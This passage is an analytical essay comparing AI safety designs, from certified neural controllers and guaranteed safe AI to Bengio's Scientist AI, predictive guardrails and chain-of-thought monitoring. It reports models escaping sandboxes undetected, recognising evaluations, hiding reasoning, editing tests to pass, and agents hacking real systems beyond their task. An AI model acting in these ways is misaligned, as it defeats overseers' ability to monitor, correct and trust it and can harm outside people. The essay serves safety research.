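Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replace the statistical test with a bound that involves no probability of error in the copy. If the planner's and the network's actions both change gradually from state to state, a network that is accurate at a training point is almost as accurate nearby. The error stays below ε if every state has a suitable training point within a distance of

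(ε − ε_D) / (L_planner + L_network),

where ε_D is the largest error at the training points, and each L is the fastest rate at which that controller's action changes with the state. For a simulated reactor with four concentrations, the distance came to 0.006, and covering the states that closely took 6.4 million training points. The network was about 35 times faster than the planner and broke no limits in 100 runs.

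The number of training points needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With four numbers, halving the distance multiplies the points by 16. The planner in Mootz and colleagues' maze used latent states of 192 numbers. A grid with only two values for each number would have about 6 × 10^57 points. Real latent states probably fill a small part of that space, but the proof needs training points throughout that part.

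The bound is harder to apply where the planner's choice jumps. Near the line where the planner switches from passing the child on the right to passing on the left, a training point just across the line gives the wrong answer, so the theorem requires a close training point on the same side. Alsmeier and colleagues also estimated L_planner from 10,000 sampled states, and the bound would be invalid if the planner's output changed faster than that estimate somewhere between the samples.

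Tolerating errors also leaves the system less room to operate. In their second example, a drone that moves up and down, the safety margins cut the allowed range of altitudes by 31% and of speeds by 37% near the end of the planning horizon. A robot in a narrow hallway may not have that much room to spare. Both teams also started from known equations for their systems, whereas LeCun's robot would have only a learned model.

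### Checking the policy while it acts

A guardrail can instead stay outside the policy, as a run-time filter (such as a latent safety filter or a control barrier function) that replaces unsafe actions. The filter works regardless of how the policy was trained, and engineers can correct the filter without retraining the policy. Nakamura and colleagues applied their filter to a controller that had learned from bad demonstrations.

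LeCun's design contains the parts for a more thorough check. The policy can propose a sequence of actions by taking turns with the world model, and the cost module could score that sequence before the robot moved. If a predicted state broke a guardrail, the robot would go back to planning. This check needs only one simulated sequence, while LeWM's planner simulates up to 9,000 in a search. Testing a single proposal also gives the agent far less opportunity to select for the world model's errors. For ordinary model-predictive control, Alsmeier and colleagues cite a similar method that validates the network's proposals as it runs and has a fallback for those that fail.

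Another option is to keep a planner but make it small. *VIGOR-MPC* (Trisovic, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a model racing car whose only view of the track comes from its own camera. A network sets the terms of the cost function, much as LeCun's configurator would, and a planner with a short horizon chooses the steering and the power. The track edges and obstacles are constraints. The controller needs less than a tenth of the computation of the long-horizon planner it learned from.

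In 100 simulated runs with random obstacles, this controller never crashed, though it once stopped before finishing the lap. A larger network trained on the same data to output steering and power directly crashed in 89 of the 100. DAgger might have narrowed the gap, since it helped with Samuel and Verma's arm. But when a network sets costs for a planner, the planner's constraints can catch some of the network's mistakes.

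Constraints don't always add much. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) did the reverse, training constrained planners to imitate driving policies learned by trial and error. With a weak policy as the teacher, the failure rate in the driving simulator CARLA fell from 24.5% to 18.0%. With a strong one, the planner only matched its teacher there. The researchers believe the benefit depends on how good the constraints are compared with the teacher.

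An agent could also return to planning whenever its policy's output is uncertain, for example when several policies trained on the same data disagree. But those policies can all be wrong together, as the predictors were when Cao and Bansal's simulated car hit a slippery patch. A failed guardrail check is a better trigger because the check tests for the harm itself.

Either trigger can fire too often for a slow planner. Suppose the policy takes a tenth of a second per action and hands one action in a hundred to a planner that needs 16 seconds. The robot would spend more than 60% of its time planning. It would also tend to start planning when it most needs to act quickly, such as when the child has just lunged for the mug. So the robot still needs a backup manoeuvre that is safe to carry out while it plans.

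## Designs that place safety in prediction or proof

LeCun's agent uses a single search to find actions that accomplish its task and satisfy its guardrails. Two rival proposals move the safety check out of the planner. Under guaranteed safe AI, any system may propose actions, but a verifier must prove them acceptable in a model of the world before they are carried out. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is a predictor that has no task of its own and estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Both proposals depend on a world model as heavily as LeCun's does, and Bengio also calls his system "safe by design".

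### A model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, gave a common name to several research programmes. They define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three parts. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and should, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

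A system must be able to satisfy its specification completely, and some cost functions cannot be completely satisfied. Once a plan meets the specification, the search gains nothing by optimizing further.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
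| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests from randomly filled templates |
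| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks for some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
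| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Sampling with a known limit on what it has missed |
| 9 | | | Proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. LeCun's design would rank low on this scale because a JEPA is a black-box simulator, and trial and error in a sandbox is closest to ad hoc testing. His rule about kitchen knives would rank higher, at level 4, if engineers wrote it in formal logic and a network identified the knives.

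People should be able to audit the model because a proof applies only to the model. If the model leaves out the child, the verifier can correctly prove that no route burns anyone. An engineer reading a model with named parts can notice that it contains no children, which is much harder to notice in a latent state. The specification also uses the model's terms, so a rule about harm needs a model that represents harm. When a model's assumptions are explicit, regulators can challenge them, and a monitor can check them while the system runs. If they no longer hold, a simpler backup controller can take over.

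Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model may be easier to make readable than a policy, since the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. That is true of chess, but nobody has written a comparable set of rules for a home, where the household robot in one of their own examples would work. The robot's world model covers the layouts of homes and the robot's limits. Its specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which someone would still have to formalize.

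### People and the open world

Dalrymple and colleagues largely agree with the objection that nobody can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate. They suggest that the model list everything a person might do, without predicting what the person will do, and that the verifier check the specification for each possibility.

Suppose a child can run at 2 metres a second and reach 0.8 metres, and the robot needs half a second to lift the mug out of reach. The child can cover 1 metre in that time, so a robot that stays at least 1.8 metres away is safe whatever the child decides to do, but it can't pass a child in a hallway. The method is much less useful for harms that depend on what people believe, because a verifier that assumes a listener might conclude anything from any sentence has to reject every sentence.

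Another objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can take the model's unreliability into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

LeCun uses this formula against language models, but here it gives a minimum. For a robot that takes 10,000 steps, ε has to be about one in a million to keep the minimum at 99%. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the real world, not from a proof.

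They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But that AI's model could be accurate without being readable. The argument also doesn't cover accidents that a robot causes because its model is bad. Their remaining reply is stronger. They say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit.

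### What the British programme has delivered

The largest test of these ideas was meant to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. Its original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would check other systems' actions against a formal world model, and to demonstrate it in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials.

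ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. It cancelled an £18 million project to develop the necessary machine learning because, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ordinary AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA also cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications. In the May 2026 programme thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, the new director, Nora Ammann, gives another reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for formal proof and on cybersecurity.

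Its results so far are mostly groundwork, and none of those described here demonstrates a gatekeeper controlling a physical system under a proof. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, some of the theory projects have closed and others are still working towards a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes another team's method for coordinating large numbers of devices on an electricity grid. ARIA is also funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

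Verifiers have advanced quickly outside the programme. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. This supports Dalrymple's decision not to fund specialized machine learning. But software is an unusually favourable case, because the world model for a program is mainly a description of the machine that runs it, which engineers designed. Better provers don't help model things nobody designed, such as how a child will behave.

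### A predictor without a task

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building an AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. This Scientist AI has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

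To act as a guardrail, the system estimates the probability that an action proposed by some other AI will cause harm. If the estimate is above a threshold that people have chosen, the guardrail blocks the action. Because several theories may fit the data, the estimate averages over them:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action)

Suppose the robot proposes the route across the rug. One theory, with a probability of 95%, is that a child playing quietly will stay put, in which case the chance of a burn is 0.1%. Another, with a probability of 5%, is that small children run to anyone who enters, in which case the chance of a burn is 30%. The weighted average is about 1.6%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1% blocks the route. A planner that used only the more likely theory would have estimated 0.1% and gone ahead.

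Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one method, the generative flow network, which learns to produce theories roughly in proportion to their probabilities. The training data also differs from a chatbot's in how it represents what people say. Bengio explains in *Introducing LawZero* that the system treats a statement as something a person did, not as a truth. If a parent writes that the coffee is cold, the system has to explain why the parent wrote it, and one possible explanation is that the parent was mistaken.

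### Why it should have no goals

Bengio and colleagues rely partly on the training objective, which has a single best solution. A simple scoring rule shows how this works. If an event happens 30% of the time and the predictor's answer is p, its average penalty under the usual logarithmic rule is

−0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p).

The expected loss is lowest at p = 0.3, where it is 0.61. Answering 0.1 instead, perhaps to stop people from worrying, raises it to 0.76. A predictor that changes its answers to influence people therefore scores worse, and more computing power should bring its answers closer to the honest one. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues fear that more computing power makes misbehaviour more likely in agents that maximize reward.

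There is no longer a single solution if the predictions affect what they predict. A widely trusted forecast that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by making depositors withdraw their money, while a forecast that it will survive can also come true. A predictor rewarded for accuracy could then choose which outcome happens. Bengio and colleagues therefore keep the training objective independent of the system's effects on the world. They also propose asking the Scientist AI what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. The system would keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder to carry out a plan over several of them.

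LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* also contrasts its predictor with chatbots, which developers train to please people and so to "care" about the effects of their answers. LawZero never trains the predictor to act or hold a conversation.

The argument about a single solution is strongest for an ideal predictor with unlimited data and computing power. A real network could answer honestly where a lie could be detected from the training data and slant its answers elsewhere. LawZero has addressed this risk in a formal safety case, which Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported in July. The case rests on assumptions and, by LawZero's own account, covers only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse or honest mistakes.

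A guardrail's errors matter a lot even without any deception, because an agent that searches through many actions can find the dangerous ones that the guardrail wrongly accepts. The probabilities also have to be accurate at very small values, and testing whether harm that a predictor rates at one in a million actually happens that rarely would take millions of household errands.

Someone also has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues write that it appears impossible to formally state the difference between right and wrong without listing every case. They hope that a good predictor will understand the word "harm" as people do. This again raises the question of whether the system reports what it represents or what a human observer would believe.

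LawZero has so far published arguments and theory, but not a working Scientist AI. Be Giant described the system in November 2026 as still under construction. According to The Logic, LawZero's immediate aim is to build a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models.

### Predictive guardrails on language-model agents

Other researchers have built guardrails of this kind around language-model agents, using ordinary models as the predictors. Their results are evidence about the guardrail's role in the design, but not about Bengio's way of training it.

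**SafePred.** Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, protect agents that operate a computer. In their example, an agent upgrades the system's version of Python to make a project run. The step looks harmless, but it breaks other software that depends on the old version. SafePred asks a language model to act as the world model. For each proposed action, the model describes in words what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the rest of the task, then lists any safety policies that the action would violate. A fixed rule converts the list into a risk score r, and the agent may choose only from the actions with

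r(a) ≤ τ,

where τ is the threshold. If no action passes, the agent receives an explanation of the risk, revises its plan and tries again.

Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks. On one, WASP, the agent also completed up to 21.4% more of its work than with guardrails that judge only the current step. But Chen and colleagues classify all the attacks in WASP as short-term risks, so that gain is weak evidence that long-range prediction helps.

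Language models are slow predictors, so *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small recurrent network that updates a latent state after every step. Like a JEPA, the network learns by predicting representations. *DreamGuard* then trains it further with safety labels so that its latent state keeps the information that signals danger.

The network produces two scores. One estimates whether the proposed action is itself hazardous. The other estimates whether the steps so far are leading towards a hazard, as when an agent finds a confidential file, moves it to a shared folder and is about to create a public link. In training, the second score's target is 1 at the hazardous step and one step before it, and declines exponentially for earlier steps. DreamGuard blocks an action if the first score is too high. It also combines that score with two running averages of the second, and puts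 the action on hold if the combination is too high. With equal weights of 1, scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 would combine to

1 − (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.76,

so several weak warnings can stop an action that none of them would stop alone.

A call to DreamGuard takes 25 milliseconds on average. In recorded runs where danger built up slowly, it intervened before the first hazardous action 96.3% of the time. When it guarded a running agent, the safety rate was 72.9% and the agent kept 90.4% of its usefulness. Lin and colleagues found that this was the best balance of safety and usefulness among the guardrails they tested, but more than a quarter of the cases were still unsafe. They set the thresholds using safe runs, which controls false alarms but doesn't guarantee any limit on missed dangers.

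**Does more prediction help?** *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent with no predictions, an agent that could consult them as advice, and an agent that had to get every eligible action past a gate that used them. In the main comparison, the same language model served as agent and predictor. The table gives the results in that order.

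| Model | Digital work: safety score out of 100 | Household tasks: completed and confirmed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

The gate improved safety on digital work for all four models, but it also multiplied token use there by 6.3, and GLM's completion rate fell by 8 percentage points. On simulated household tasks, only Gemini clearly benefited. The agents were much better at finishing these tasks than at finishing them safely. Without predictions, for example, GPT-5.6-Terra completed 97.5% of them, but only 27.5% with confirmed safety.

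Small differences in the table may mean little. When the predictor was optional, GPT-5.6-Terra never used it on household tasks, yet its share of safe completions fell by 5.5 points. The forecasts can't have caused the drop, so chance or a change in the instructions must have.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, with seven models. Because most actions are safe, a model could have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the risky ones. If 95% of actions are safe, a predictor that always answers "safe" is 95% accurate but misses every risky action. Predictions also got worse further into the future, where a predictive guardrail is supposed to have its advantage.

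Some of the safety gains remained when the researchers corrupted the predictions before the agent received them. One explanation is that any warning, correct or not, makes an agent reconsider. Agents also committed violations later in a task even after receiving predictions that the researchers had checked in a sandbox. A guardrail's safety score is therefore poor evidence that its world model works.

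### The six premises again

The table compares what the two rival designs need with the premises behind LeCun's safety claim.

| LeCun's premise | Guaranteed safe AI | Scientist AI as a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| The costs express what people want | Keeps it for the specification, not for the task | Keeps it for the definition of harm and the threshold |
| The costs read the right facts | Replaces it with an audit of what the model's terms mean | Keeps it, because the predictor must report what it represents |
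| Predictions hold for the selected plans | Keeps it, because reality must stay within what the model allows | Keeps it, with some protection from averaging over theories |
| The guardrails outweigh the task | Drops it | Drops it |
| Every action passes through the planner | Every action passes the verifier, or developers verify the policy beforehand | Every action passes the guardrail |
| Operators can still correct the system | Keeps it, with help from time limits and backup controllers | Keeps it for the guarded agent |

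A gate works like a hard constraint, so the argument no longer needs the premise about weights. The task objective can also be wrong without making the system unsafe, as long as the gate catches every harmful result. Safety therefore depends more on the specification. For example, a gate that checks only for burns would approve a plan to shut the child in a bedroom.

Guaranteed safe AI can ease the problem with fast policies, because a proof about a policy covers every action the policy takes within the model. It also assumes that people can understand the world model well enough to audit it and that someone can find the proof. The recent progress in software makes the second assumption more plausible than it was in 2024.

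Scientist AI adds the premise that the predictor has no goals. A similar claim could be made for LeCun's world model, which also learns mainly by predicting, but LeCun connects it to a planner that has goals. Bengio's guardrail also monitors an agent with goals, and if that agent resists shutdown, the predictor must classify the resistance as harmful before the guardrail can block it.

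## Explicit planners and language-model agents compared

Most of the agents that a guardrail like Bengio's would monitor today are language models. They write software and operate computers, while the published planners push blocks and lift cups. Any comparison therefore has to use the record of language-model agents and the design of planners. This biases the comparison in favor of planners, because a design has no record of accidents.

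| Question | Explicit planner | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the goal? | In a cost function, separate from the world model | Spread across the trained parameters and the prompt |
| Who can read it? | Engineers can read the formula, but not the latent state it scores | Anyone can read the prompt, and nobody can yet read the rest reliably |
| How do people change it? | They edit a term, and the next search uses it | They rewrite the prompt or train the model further |
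| What can people inspect while it works? | Predicted states and their scores | Written reasoning and actions |
| How does common sense about people's wishes get in? | Through a cost term that someone writes or trains | Through human text and human ratings |
| What does strong optimization do? | Search exploits errors in the world model and the costs | Training exploits errors in the reward |

### Reading a goal and changing it

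Suppose a manufacturer wants to know whether its household robot would carry hot coffee past a child to save time. If the robot runs an explicit planner, an engineer can read the cost function and compare the guardrail's weight with the most a shortcut could save. This comparison doesn't require running the robot, and it holds for every errand on which the cost function receives the right facts. If a language model controls the robot, the engineer can read its instruction to keep hot drinks away from children, but has to run tests to find out how strongly the model follows it.

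Developers of language models have to base their safety arguments on that kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (goals or dispositions that the developers did not intend) that nobody knows about. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, on how the company trained the current ones, and on an assessment of their behaviour. The company lists as one limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

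Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication.

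Recognizing tests is a practical problem with language-model agents. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A planner's cost function gives the same latent state the same score whether or not anyone is testing the planner. The encoder still needs testing, since a small rotation of the latent space can disable a guardrail whose formula looks fine, but nothing in a JEPA's training rewards the encoder for recognizing a test. Reading the cost functions can therefore replace part of the testing for a planner, at least while engineers write them by hand. Engineers would have to test a learned cost for empathy.

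People can quickly change the goals of either kind of agent, but changing a planner's cost function takes an engineer, while a parent can instruct a language model in ordinary words and rely on its common sense for whatever the instructions leave out.

The prompt is also open to people who shouldn't be changing the goal. According to 金融界, LeCun said in Seoul that language models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around their safety rules. A planner's fixed guardrail term doesn't take instructions as input, so no prompt can override it.

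### Scores and reasons

Before it acts, a planner predicts a set of states and scores each one. On the coffee errand, its log would show how much the guardrail added to the score of the route across the rug. The planner used those scores to choose its route, so an engineer who reads them knows why the robot went round the sofa.

The predicted states are much less useful to the engineer, who can't read them without a decoder.

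A language-model agent often writes out its reasoning before it acts, which researchers call a chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Bengio and colleagues (2025) recommended searching this text for signs of intent to misbehave. The text can contain reasons that a list of scores would not, such as that the parents seem to be in a hurry. But the written reasons may not be the ones that produced the action, and Korbak and colleagues warned that the opportunity to monitor agents this way may be fragile.

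The case for monitoring language-model agents through their written reasoning has already weakened. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase that control. Models that predict text better can also reason better without writing anything down. The researchers consider these measurements imperfect proxies, but they expect models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

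*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

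If the text stops being informative, monitors have to rely on actions. The institute tested such a monitor by having models try to escape from simulated sandboxes with their developers' safeguards turned off. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of its runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

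Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline in written reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where C is the reasoning, Y is the output, and H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that an agent will delete a file or keep it, and the reasoning raises the probability of deletion to 90%. The reader's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the reasoning was worth 0.53 bits. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved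 in all three.

A planner would undergo a similar decline as reactive policies replaced planning, much as GPT-6 Astra can solve a problem without writing out its steps. For now, people can learn more from a language model's reasoning than from a planner's latent states, but they have more reason to trust the planner's scores.

### What reinforcement learning brings back

Imitation seemed to soften the old worries about misspecified goals, because a system that copies people will mostly do a task the way people do it. But developers now also train agents by reinforcement learning on tasks such as making a program pass its tests. A common form of this training rewards success and penalizes drifting away from the original model. If π₀(x) is the original probability of a behaviour x, r(x) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

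π(x) ∝ π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β).

Suppose the original model solves a programming task honestly in 1% of attempts, cheats in 0.1% (perhaps by editing the tests), and fails in the rest. The reward is 1 whenever the tests pass, and β is 0.1. Training makes every passing attempt, honest or not, about 22,000 times more likely relative to a failing one, so cheating rises from 0.1% of attempts to 9%.

On a harder task that the model solves honestly in only 0.01% of attempts, cheating rises to 87%. Human examples therefore give less protection as tasks become harder for the model to do acceptably, even though developers most want help with the hardest tasks.

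Some observed behaviour fits this picture, such as o3 rewriting a timer when asked to speed up a program. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models whose outputs are improving faster in appearance than in quality, especially on tasks that are hard to check, where the reward is also most likely to be wrong. This doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is the cause, but the companies are taking the possibility seriously. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning after a series of incidents in 2026. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks that companies use to measure alignment.

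So the specification problem has partly returned, this time through the reward. Correcting a planner's cost function improves its next plan, but the habits that a language model learned from a bad reward stay in its parameters after developers correct the reward. However, a language model also keeps many habits from human text that nobody had to specify, while a planner has none to fall back on when its cost function is wrong. In the easier programming example, most of the language model's successes are still honest.

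### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and it later found a fourth. In August, AISI reported an incident from its own testing.

"Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini in an interview published in October. He blamed leaky sandboxes and called the incidents "totally preventable". In Seoul less than two weeks later, he gave much the same explanation for AI-related cyberattacks on South Korean financial firms.

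Anthropic's four incidents support his view well. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude was taking cybersecurity tests whose instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The tests involved breaking into computers, and a working sandbox would have contained the attacks. The incidents were also rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other case as severe.

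A planner might have made the same mistake. A guardrail against attacking real computers works only if the latent state distinguishes real computers from simulated ones, and the instructions in these tests were misleading about which were real.

AISI's incident is harder to attribute to a leak, because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the agents "took sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task". Better containment would still have helped, and AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring.

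LeCun's defence depends on what "asked" means. If it means what the operators wanted, AISI's incident contradicts the defence. If it means the literal task, LeCun is describing the specification problem, which explicit planners also have.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In a letter to Congress, the company attributed them to the misconfiguration rather than to misaligned goals. It later walked back that letter, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

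The two explanations are compatible. Poor containment explains how the harm reached real systems, and the alignment issues help explain why the agents kept going. *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a researcher who fears that the gap between safety researchers and security professionals could itself do great harm. Safety researchers know how models deceive their evaluators and security professionals know how attackers think, but neither group knows enough about the other's work. Blocking an agent's connections to outside computers would help with either kind of system, because the block doesn't depend on the agent's goals.

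### A language model that writes the costs

The two designs can also work together. In LeCun's architecture, the obvious place for a language model is the configurator, which turns a request into subgoals and cost terms.

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic system of this kind. A language model first put the requested movement into plain words, then turned that description into code that set the terms and weights of a reward. A planner used model-predictive control to find the movements. The system handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the language model called ready-made skills. Users could correct the result in ordinary language.

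Guardrails can also come from language. In *VoxPoser*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked a robot to open a drawer while watching out for a vase. A language model wrote code that located both objects and marked regions of a three-dimensional map to approach or avoid, and a planner found a path through the map.

Much of the strongest argument for the planner still applies to this combination, since engineers can read, edit and test the cost function before the robot moves. But every request produces a new cost function, so a person or program has to audit each one. The code in both systems also refers by name to things such as a joint or a vase. To use the same method with a JEPA, engineers would first have to connect the word "child" to the latent state.

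A language model that writes the cost function contributes only part of its common sense, because it writes the function before the planner has found any plans. It may include a term for keeping coffee away from the child but omit one that would stop the planner from shutting the child in a bedroom. The language model could also review the planner's best plan if a decoder described the predicted states in words. This would take one call per plan, instead of the thousands needed to judge every candidate.

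The number of retries then matters a lot. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves 2% of harmful plans, independently each time, and the planner has 300 harmful plans that score better than any safe one. If the planner keeps submitting its next-best plan after each rejection, the reviewer has a 99.8% chance of approving a harmful one. If it has to stop and ask a person after three rejections, the chance is about 6%.

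A planner whose costs are written by a language model also has that model's weaknesses. If the model reads text in the house, a note on the fridge could change the robot's objective. If developers train the model by reinforcement learning on how many errands the robot completes, they reward it for writing task costs that outweigh the guardrails. Engineers can prevent this by making the guardrails hard constraints that the language model cannot edit, but only for harms they know how to specify.
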